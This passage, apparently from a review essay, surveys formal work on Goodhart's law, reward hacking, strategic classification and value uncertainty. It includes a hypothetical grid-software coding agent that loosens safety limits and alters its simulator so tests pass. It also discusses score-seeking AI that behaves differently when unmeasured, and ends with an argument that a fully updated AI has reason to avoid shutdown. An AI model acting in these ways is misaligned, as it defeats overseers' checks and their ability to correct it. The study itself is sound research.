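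The unhackable proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.1 points and the second none, but the owner would value them at 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. They prove that a proxy is hackable, meaning some change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal, unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the goal rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the policy will raise one and lower the other.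 The result still holds if the agent can choose only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

For a finite list of policies, they report that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. One can find it by starting from the goal's rewards and adjusting them gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them as the goal does or reverses that ranking.

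The same paper applies the idea to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Even with the right reward, such an agent can prefer a plan that is worse in reality, and for large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. But more capable agents may have better models, which could reduce this source of error.

Unhackable proxies are rare partly because the definition is so strict. If the cleaning robot got 1.001 points for the kitchen instead of 1, the proxy would be hackable, yet a robot that maximized it would still clean all three rooms. A proxy is also hackable if it undervalues something excellent that the agent would never discover. Skalse and colleagues mention that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but they conclude that learned rewards "cannot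 be safely optimized", which is more than the theorem shows.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to the harm people worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition as requiring that the proxy correlate with the goal under some reference policy, and that maximizing the proxy give a worse result than that policy. The slightly overpaid cleaning robot is harmless by this definition. Gans's three-reply example still counts as reward hacking, because maximizing a proxy with a correlation of 0.88 gave worse answers than the base policy.

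### Where proxy and goal part

The weighted sums also explain why optimizing a proxy can raise the goal's score before lowering it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points form a shape with flat walls, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its score rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, following it initially raises both scores. Eventually the path reaches a wall and has to turn along it, and moving in the new direction may lower the goal's score.

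In a two-dimensional version, let the goal be y and the proxy x + y, which are 45 degrees apart. The agent starts at (0, 0), and the walls require that x + 2y is at most 3 and that y is at least −1. The agent first moves diagonally to (1, 1), raising the goal from 0 to 1. It then slides along the wall to (5, −1), which raises the proxy from 2 to 4 but lowers the goal from 1 to −1. With a proxy of 0.4x + y, only 22 degrees from the goal, the agent would turn the other way at the wall and the goal would keep rising. A small change in the proxy can therefore lead the agent to a very different end point.

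More optimization makes a fall in the true goal's score more likely. Each stretch of the path gains less proxy score per unit of distance than the one before, so later stretches are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction and have more room to point away from the goal.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues created many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. They call this common, though about four in five cases had no such fall. The figure counts any fall, however small, and depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

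### How much a designer would have to specify

The theorems so far don't establish how precise an objective must be before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to measure the required precision in bits. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Such an objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. Developers can instead score the actions themselves, as when they train a system to imitate people, but this leaves the system less room to find new methods.

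In their model, a designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe:

- The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve on average without any information about the environment or the goal. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.
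- The primordial value is the best average result from fully optimizing an objective that contains no information about the goal. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them.

The safety threshold can be anywhere from slightly above the primordial value up to the contemporary value, and anything below it counts as catastrophic. At the top of this range, a "catastrophe" is only an outcome worse than a useless agent would produce. The word fits better when the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher, which is the intended case.

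One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix this loophole once they knew about it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

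Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the goal. Let T be the safety threshold and let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result. Let p be the attainability, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. (If outcomes differ, p is the highest such chance.) The proxy must then contain at least

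(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))] bits.

Suppose T is 0.5, B is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The bracketed term is then about 4 bits, so the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

A simplified case explains the formula. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, and that only one in a million will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which ones will be attainable, so we can picture all outcomes sorted into a million groups, only one of which will be available to the agent. The proxy has to give its top score to a safe outcome in about half of these groups. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 0.1 to 50 per cent takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits in total.

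### Is the requirement prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues think it is. They suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. Half a megabyte, by contrast, is roughly the text of a novel. If each human comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, a designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. (Meeting the minimum wouldn't guarantee safety.)

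Reaching their estimate takes far smaller values. The bracket measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/B, so reducing B from a thousandth to a trillionth raises it from 4 bits to 19. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, B would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Attainability (p) has more effect, since lowering it to one in a trillion would raise the original half megabyte to half a terabyte.

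Such numbers are conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Almost all possible records would be meaningless, and no agent could produce one exact record on demand. But many records would differ only in trivial details. Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one record is good would give no information about another that differs by a single log entry.

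People's preferences don't assign an independent reward to each outcome. Assuming that they do also accounts for much of the difficulty of specifying a safe proxy in the model. If one megabyte were enough to describe a designer's preferences completely, a safe proxy would need at most a megabyte of information about them. No such short description is possible when a huge number of outcomes have independent rewards.

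The paper acknowledges this limitation and responds with Theorem 2, which groups outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, and different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. The paper argues that this generalization probably won't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment where the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, so the requirement doesn't fall at all.

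That answer depends on the all-or-none assumption. If each cell instead contained a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent could reach at least one outcome in 63 per cent of cells, and the minimum would drop from 4 million bits to about 6.

The electricity grid seems closer to this second case. The agent can't choose the weather, so it can't produce a record that requires a particular month of rain. But the designer cares about the electricity supply, so records of a well-run grid in different weather belong in the same cell, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. The all-or-none assumption is more plausible for outcomes that depend on a single fact about the world, such as whether a certain technology is possible.

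Even Theorem 2 assumes that learning about one cell reveals nothing about another, but a simple rule such as "longer blackouts are worse" provides information about many cells at once. The independence assumption may be more realistic for strange outcomes that nobody has thought about, where existing preferences offer little guidance. The theorem describes precisely how a fixed objective could need too much information, but it doesn't establish that real objectives do.

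The result also concerns an agent that explicitly maximizes a fixed objective. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze it, and Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing its reward once people are using it. Turner raised the question of whether trained agents behave as though they were. Marklund and colleagues also leave open how much continually updating the objective would help.

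### Why limited capability can beat doing nothing

Theorem 3 in the same paper covers weaker optimization, with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. If some of these policies are better than others, but nobody can tell which, then however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy optimized with some positive amount of pressure gives a better average result than the uninformed policies. The authors call this "Goldilocks' Law".

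The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise. Under slight optimization pressure, the agent shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, which are slightly better on average. The gain per unit of pressure is initially proportional to how much the uninformed policies vary in true value. Theorem 3 doesn't give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop, and it provides no guarantee for a proxy with a systematic bias.

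Strong optimization of a noisy proxy can do worse than no optimization in this model because the agent can choose among everything it is able to bring about, and most of that is much worse than what an uninformed policy would normally produce. Selecting only among a base policy's own outputs, with independent errors, can't on average do worse than picking one at random.

### When capability widens the gap

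Greater capability doesn't necessarily make an imperfect proxy more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε for any policy the agent could choose, the policy that maximizes the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound holds however capable the agent is, and it follows from the same reasoning as the bound on harm from overfitting.

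The limit has to cover every policy the agent could find, though, including untested ones. A more capable agent has more policies available, so an ε that was accurate for its predecessor may be too small. In the clinic, an agent that could move at most six hours away from follow-ups would never leave patients worse off than at the start, but one that could move almost all eight might do enormous harm with the same proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

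In these models, the gap therefore grows when new abilities let an agent push omitted attributes further down, doing so frees resources for the counted ones, and nobody updates the objective in time. The models don't predict a growing gap if the omitted attributes can't fall below a secure minimum, if they don't compete with the counted ones, or if the proxy is close enough to the goal that pursuing it never leads the agent away from the goal. Maier and colleagues think nobody can know in advance when the proxy will fail, because nobody can express the true goal formally. That seems too strong where someone can reliably limit the error, but nobody has shown how to do so for a broad goal such as human welfare.

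Greater capability can also make the problem easier in one respect. In Theorem 1, a safe proxy needs less information when attainability is higher. If an agent could bring about any outcome, the designer would only need to rank one safe outcome at the top, and the 4 million bits would shrink to 4. The requirement is largest when the agent can reach only a tiny share of outcomes and the designer can't predict which ones.

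These theorems mostly prove that dangerous proxies exist under certain conditions, and they don't establish how often developers would choose one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* acknowledges this limitation in its results. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that people might use, and its model doesn't include one.

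## Interventions and people who respond to the metric

In most of the models so far, the proxy's errors exist before anyone optimizes it. But an intervention can also create errors, as when the Bank of England's reform changed how banks behaved. People who respond to a metric can create them too, as they did in Hanoi once rat tails were worth money.

### Three ways to break a correlation

Manheim and Garrabrant's causal Goodhart has three versions, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

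An intervention can act on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. For example, an infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A doctor who wants fewer infections but only prescribes fever reducers will get normal readings from patients who are still infected. An intervention can also change the metric directly, for instance by cooling the thermometer. Neither action affects the infection, and afterwards the thermometer no longer shows who is ill.

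The regulator can also intervene on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose that how much children read affects both their vocabulary scores and the quality of their essays. Each result equals the amount of reading plus its own noise, and all three quantities are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Vocabulary and essay quality then have a correlation of 0.5. A school can reach an average vocabulary score of 2 in several ways:

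| What the school does | Average vocabulary score | Average essay quality |
|---|---|---|
| Admits only children who already score 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Drills every child on the test's word list until they score 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises every child's reading to 2 | 2 | 2 |

Selection works because children with high scores have usually read more. Drilling raises the scores without changing how much anyone reads, so the essays stay the same. Getting children to read more improves both scores and essays, but it reduces the correlation between them to zero, because only noise now separates one child from another. The test no longer shows who writes best. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skills and two tests become less correlated. They point out that pupils may be no worse off, but pushing further on the metric can then be counterproductive.

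Garrabrant suggests checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* objects that people can't infer causal structure well, even from randomized trials, unless they test every combination of factors. That seems too pessimistic for a single intervention. A school could drill half its classes, chosen at random, and compare their essays with those from the other classes. The result might not carry over to other schools, but it would expose the problem in this one.

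Learning algorithms can make the same mistake. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton tested on a simple example whether standard algorithms would try to influence something that merely correlated with their objective. An off-policy method, which can learn from behaviour other than its current policy's, did so, while an on-policy method, which learns from what its current policy does, did not. In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning without regard to causal structure can pull a proxy away from the goal. They distinguish an ordinary shared cause from a "cascading" structure and a new one they call "mirror confounding". This establishes a possible cause of failure, but not how large the effect is in practice.

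### Agents with their own aims and agents paid by the metric

Adversarial Goodhart takes two forms, depending on whether the agent already had a reason to exploit the metric or the regulator supplied one.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an agent with its own aims, the metric is the regulator's goal G plus an unrelated term X, and the agent has a goal A. Suppose A, G and X are independent standard normal variables, and the agent removes every state where A and X have opposite signs. If the regulator then picks a state where the metric is 2, A averages 0.67 instead of zero. G still averages 1, as it would without the agent's interference, so the agent gains without making the regulator worse off. The regulator does worse if the agent keeps only states where A times X is large, because X then tends to be far from zero, which makes the metric a noisier guide to G.

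In a cobra effect, the regulator pays for the metric, which adds the metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent may then find a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored because it never varied. Before Hanoi's government offered a bounty on rat tails, for example, it had no reason to think about people raising rats for them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal version, in which the agent only selects. A school paid by its average test score could raise that score by turning away weak applicants, without changing what anybody learns.

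Ending payments based on the metric removes a paid agent's reason to game it, but an agent with its own aims still has a reason to do so for as long as the regulator uses the metric to make decisions.

### A pass mark that applicants can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people's responses to a metric as a game. Its opening example is that children from homes with many books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who knew this could buy an attic full of unread ones. In the game, Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant sees the rule and can change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will change his features to gain acceptance only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants her decisions to match the correct classification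 of his original features.

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a school wants to admit only those above 60. Faking points takes effort, so it is worthwhile only for applicants less than 10 points short of the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, everyone above 50 gets in, and the school wrongly accepts 10 per cent of all applicants. If the school raises the pass mark to 70, it admits everyone above 60 and nobody else.

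The higher pass mark doesn't reduce the amount of faking. Applicants between 50 and 60 used to fake, and now those between 60 and 70 do, even though they were qualified all along. The solution also assumes that faking costs everyone the same. If half of the applicants can fake at a cost of 0.1 per point, they can gain almost 20 points, and no pass mark brings the error rate below 5 per cent.

Finding a good rule can be difficult even when Jury knows the costs. Hardt and colleagues provide an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, where each set of features has a value and Contestant's cost of changing from one set to another is roughly the difference between their values. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity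 of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. Both hardness results are about the worst case. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, although they had only a rough estimate of spammers' costs. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) still describes the field as "far from being applicable in real social settings".

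### Correct predictions and wasted effort

Charles Goodhart later co-wrote a model of the problem for predictions that are numbers instead of pass or fail. In Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, a statistician fits a linear formula to historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the formula. People in the next generation, who each want a high predicted score, can then alter their features at a known cost.

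Suppose the formula gives one feature a weight of 2, and altering it by *a* costs 2*a*². The best choice is to alter it by 0.5, which adds 1 to the predicted score and costs 0.5. Everyone's score is then 1 too high. The statistician can correct this by subtracting 1 from every prediction, but people will still alter the feature, because anyone who stopped would get a score 1 point too low. The predictions are now accurate, and everyone pays 0.5 for nothing. (If costs depend on the percentage change in a feature, the statistician has to reduce its weight instead of subtracting a constant.)

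In this model, the bias grows with the square of the weight, so a formula with smaller weights leads to less manipulation. Statisticians often penalize large weights to reduce overfitting. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will choose a smaller penalty than would be best for society, because the burden of manipulation falls on other people.

### Predictions that change the outcome

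A prediction can also alter what it predicts even when nobody is gaming it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Strategic classification is a special case of their framework. They assume that a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data, rather than modelling people's motives.

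Perdomo and colleagues' worked example uses a biased coin, but it can be adapted to loans. Half of the borrowers are high-risk and half are low-risk. Without the bank's influence, 70 per cent of the high-risk group would default. Each percentage point by which the bank's prediction for this group exceeds 50 raises its default rate by 0.2 points. If the bank predicts 70 per cent, 74 per cent default. If it then retrains on the new data and predicts 74 per cent, 74.8 per cent default. With repeated retraining, the prediction approaches 75 per cent, where it matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

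But another model has a lower error. If the low-risk group responds in the mirror-image way, the bank minimises its average squared error by predicting 83.3 per cent for the high-risk group. Only 76.7 per cent then default, so the prediction is too high, but the two groups' default rates have moved closer to 0 and 100 per cent, which makes defaults easier to predict. The error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A bank that judged its model by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have a reason to push risky borrowers into default.

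Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Even a predictor that passes demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it produces can have the highest possible average loss on them, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows.

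### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues' game treats every response as gaming, because Jury cares only about Contestant's original features. But some parents might read the new books with their children. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, count a response as improvement if it raises a person's true quality, and as gaming if it changes the prediction but not the quality. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers simply contribute more. The company's data could show the same correlation in both cases.

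Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that reward improvement could also be used to discover causes. They consider two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, where people can change only one. A designer then uses the method to look for a rule that improves the other. Under a mild assumption, such a rule exists only if the variable people can change is the cause. Observational data usually can't show which variable is the cause, so the designer needs experiments or prior knowledge. A designer could still choose a single good rule by luck, and the researchers say their results don't make causal knowledge unattainable.

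A metric can improve behaviour even if it isn't a cause of the goal. In another of their examples, effort affects quality and quality affects a score, but raising the score directly does nothing for quality. The rule rewards only the score. People can change their effort, their score or both, and the outcome depends on whether doing one makes the other cheaper. For one choice of costs, the results are:

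| Raising effort and score together | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Costs less than raising each separately | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Costs the same | +1.00 | 0 |
| Costs more | +1.25 | −0.75 |

All three rows have the same metric and causal diagram, but publishing the rule improves quality in one, doesn't change it in another and reduces it in the last. In the last row, people cut back on real effort because that effort makes the score harder to raise.

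### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists call activities complements if doing one makes the other cheaper, and substitutes if it makes the other more expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this distinction to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Their main example is a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order skills such as creative thinking, which they don't. If the test measures her work on basic skills exactly, the best bonus per unit of that work is

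B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Here B₁ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on higher-order skills, which the test doesn't measure. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs and equals the amount of unmeasured work she gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 12. If the two kinds of work don't affect each other, the best bonus is 10. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on higher-order skills, the best bonus falls to 4. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −2, so the school should discourage test preparation. If the two are complements and each extra hour on basic skills adds half an hour on higher-order skills, the best bonus rises to 16. If the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

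In a more extreme model, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worth nothing if he takes no care. The builder is happy to work up to a certain point and doesn't mind how he divides his effort. For a fixed wage, he will divide it as the homeowner asks, but with any bonus for finishing on time, he will put it all into speed. The fixed wage is therefore best even if he doesn't mind risk. This result depends on the builder being willing to do some careful work without a bonus, since someone who worked only for rewards would do nothing for a fixed wage.

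Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure, with strong incentives, and someone else does the rest. They think their theory fits fast-food chains, where franchisees typically keep at least 90 per cent of sales but managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own their restaurants, so they also have a reason to protect the restaurants' long-term value. Other differences between franchisees and managers could contribute to the pattern.

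Publishing a metric is therefore likely to improve behaviour if the easiest way to score well is to do what people want, and if this doesn't take time away from valuable work that nobody measures. The English eye hospital failed the second condition, because new and follow-up appointments competed for the same clinic time.

### Is an AI system a tool or a second agent?

Manheim and Garrabrant mention in a footnote that the same act can belong to different categories. A teacher who changes pupils' grades is a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but not if the teacher is an agent working under one. Similarly, an AI system that a developer trains on a metric could be either the means by which the developer optimizes or a separate party that responds to the developer's choices.

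Whether an AI system has aims makes little difference during training, because training selects for high scores either way, and strategic classification requires only that. If the developer closes a loophole and trains the system again, training will favour whatever scores best under the new rule.

Whether a system is a tool or an agent that cares about its score matters more once training is over. A tool's flaws stay the same until someone changes it, so tests on a representative sample give some evidence of how it will behave later. An agent that cares about its score could respond to a new rule without further training, and behave differently when it could tell that nobody was measuring. Hiding the metric might restrain such an agent but would not affect a tool. The better test for this kind of agent is whether the system pursues the score when that conflicts with what its user asked for.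 Telling it that the scoring rule has changed and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match is a weaker test, because the system may just be following instructions.

The designer also needs to know the cost of gaming to use either the pass-mark solution or Hennessy and Goodhart's correction. For people, the price of books or an hour's work gives some idea. For AI systems the cost is harder to estimate, and it probably falls as they become more capable. In the pass-mark example, a mark of 70 led to no mistakes when faking cost 0.2 per point. If the cost fell to 0.1 for everyone, the same mark would admit everyone above 50.

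## Agents that doubt their proxy, and goals without definite content

A designer who can't find every flaw in a proxy could build an agent that expects flaws and treats the proxy as evidence about the goal. The agent would list the goals people might have, give each a probability, and choose the action that does best on average, weighted by those probabilities. This is similar to using shrinkage to correct an inflated estimate, except that the agent is unsure what it should be estimating. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski calls uncertainty about values the "classic response" to the lack of a perfect objective.

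### Spreading effort across possible goals

Take the clinic that divides ten hours between new patients (*a* hours) and follow-ups (*b* hours). Suppose an AI scheduler knows that the owner cares about only one of the two groups, but not which. It gives probability p to the goal ln *a* and 1 − p to the goal ln *b*, and maximizes

p ln *a* + (1 − p) ln *b*.

At the best split, an extra hour adds the same weighted value for either group, so p/*a* = (1 − p)/*b*, which gives *a* = 10p. With half the weight on each goal, each group gets five hours, and a small change in the weights changes the schedule only slightly. If the candidate goals are *a* and *b* without the logarithms, all ten hours go to whichever group has more weight, even if that weight is only 50.1 per cent.

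Armstrong's argument depends on this difference. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, and each variable equals the square root of what the agent spends on it. People care about 105 of the variables, but the agent can identify only five of them. If it considers only those five, it spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105, it spends a third of the budget on the known five and spreads the rest over the other 1,000, which raises the expected average from 0.67 to 1.17.

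Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables much harder to raise. The agent almost gives up on them, although people probably care about several. If losing any one variable people care about would be terrible, the average is the wrong objective, so he replaces it with the lowest value among the 105 they care about. Once about 40 variables are hard to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all 1,005 to the same level.

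An agent unsure of its goal can be right to pursue only the likeliest candidate. In Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), a robot earns reward either for each turn it spends in a square on the left or for each turn in a square on the right, and it doesn't know which. It thinks the left is slightly more likely, so it goes there and stays forever. Armstrong argues that, before learning the probabilities, even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted a policy of picking the likelier square and staying there, because going back and forth wastes turns. He thinks people fear such results because their real goals have diminishing returns, which the robot's two candidate goals lack.

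Armstrong thinks Goodhart effects needn't cause undue worry if the agent averages over all its candidate goals, puts them on comparable scales, includes diminishing returns where they exist, and gives the ideal goal a reasonable probability. Without comparable scales, the agent would favour whichever candidate has the largest numbers. He considers the last condition the hardest to ensure. An agent that prefers simple explanations will give a simple proxy a higher probability than a complicated goal, even if people want the complicated one.

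In the clinic example with logarithmic goals, a goal with weight w gets a share w of the hours, and its value ends up ln(1/w) below the best possible. This loss is 2.3 points for a weight of 10 per cent and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. A goal that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, so its loss is unlimited.

Without diminishing returns, even a large weight on the true goal may not protect it. Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) suggests that the true goal needs more than half the weight to guarantee it any consideration. If every candidate goal is scored from 0 to 1, a weight of 60 per cent guarantees the true goal at least a third of its maximum, but 50 per cent guarantees nothing. An agent split evenly between paperclips and staples may just make whichever is more efficient to produce. Armstrong replied that this worst case requires roughly linear goals. Demski preferred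 not to assume anything about resources, and hoped that plausible candidates would overlap, since they all have to fit the same evidence.

*All I know is Goodhart* points out that people's fear of Goodhart's law is also evidence about their goals. In the nail factory, the proxy V counts straight pieces of metal and the goal U counts nails. An odd alternative to U is 2V − U, which rewards metal other than nails. V is halfway between U and 2V − U, so V alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But if maximizing V lowered U, it would raise 2V − U. People who worry about maximizing V are therefore more likely to want U than 2V − U.

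### Reading a reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose a way to get the probabilities from a reward that someone has already written. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind, and her training maps contain no lava, but the robot later encounters some.

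The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. The probability that Alice writes a given reward is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward on the training maps),

where the average is over the behaviour that her written reward produces, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot considers many possible true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is, given what she wrote. A true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava. The robot therefore learns something about grass and nothing about lava.

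This doubt doesn't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut through one lava square saves four steps worth 1 point each, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Lava is worth zero on average, so the shortcut gains 4 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize that averaging over rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. They therefore make the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones, under which the shortcut loses 6 points. But such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

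An averaging robot would also avoid the lava if it started with better beliefs, for instance that it might lose 100 points by entering lava but could never gain more than 10. Armstrong generalizes this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He argues that if there is a good reason to plan for the worst, designers can build that reason into the candidate goals, and the agent can then weigh the danger against other things. A commenter suggested an exception for opponents who deliberately choose the worst case, such as an enemy deciding where to lay landmines.

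In simulations on grid maps, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to a real target, where both sensors agreed. In harder versions, it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements. It still avoided lava fairly well, but did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target.

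Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designers set the value of one action to zero under every reward, the robot will take that action unless an alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by assigning zero to the average features of the training maps, which draws the robot towards familiar situations. This worked partly because the new maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava.

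More training environments would reduce the number of things the robot has to guess. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write one reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate pieces of evidence. The paper reports that this was easier for designers and gave better results. The robot still wouldn't know about a danger that was missing from all the environments.

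### Goals and mistakes the agent hasn't considered

Demski's main objection is that an average of imperfect proxies is another imperfect proxy. It may tolerate more optimization before it fails, but it is unclear why it should tolerate an unlimited amount. Bayesian guarantees usually require that one of the hypotheses be true, so they don't hold when the hypotheses omit the true goal. Further evidence may not help, because the agent's beliefs can keep shifting indefinitely.

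Armstrong agrees that the problem remains if the agent's candidates omit a key variable. If the candidates include only economic output and human survival, no set of weights will make the agent care about happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category can be as bad. An agent that treats conscious minds as one good among many, when everything else depends on them, might trade them away. Misjudging how many variables of each kind matter is usually less serious, because it mostly rescales parts of the objective.

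He replied to Demski by defining the goal through a procedure that builds it from observations of people. The right answer is then on the list by definition, if the list is long enough. The difficulty is then in choosing the procedure. Demski thought it safer to design for the case where no hypothesis is exactly right, partly because people don't quite have a utility function.

The agent also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and this model is also a proxy. Inverse reward design assumes a simple pattern of errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic bias to later work. If Alice habitually gave speed too much weight, the robot would conclude that she wanted speed, and more rewards from her would make it more certain of that.

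A person can act optimally and still leave an agent unsure of their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is optimal under both the true goal and a rival. Suppose the true goal has k optimal actions and the rival has m, including those k. If the agent starts out thinking the two goals equally likely and assumes that the person picks at random among optimal actions, then seeing this action raises the probability of the true goal to only m/(m + k), which is 75 per cent when k = 1 and m = 3. If the two goals have exactly the same optimal actions, the agent can never tell them apart by watching the person in that situation.

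### When the agent has finished learning

Uncertainty about its goal seems to give an agent a reason to accept correction, because people who want to switch it off probably know something about the goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that this reason disappears once the agent has learned all it can, which he calls the problem of "fully updated deference".

Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and an outcome is worth 1 if it serves the true goal and 0 otherwise. Acting on a guess is worth about 0.33. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal, though less skilfully than the AI could, and achieve 0.8, so it prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could keep running and watch people until it is 95 per cent sure of the goal, and acting then is worth 0.95. An AI that can foresee this has a reason from the start to avoid being switched off.

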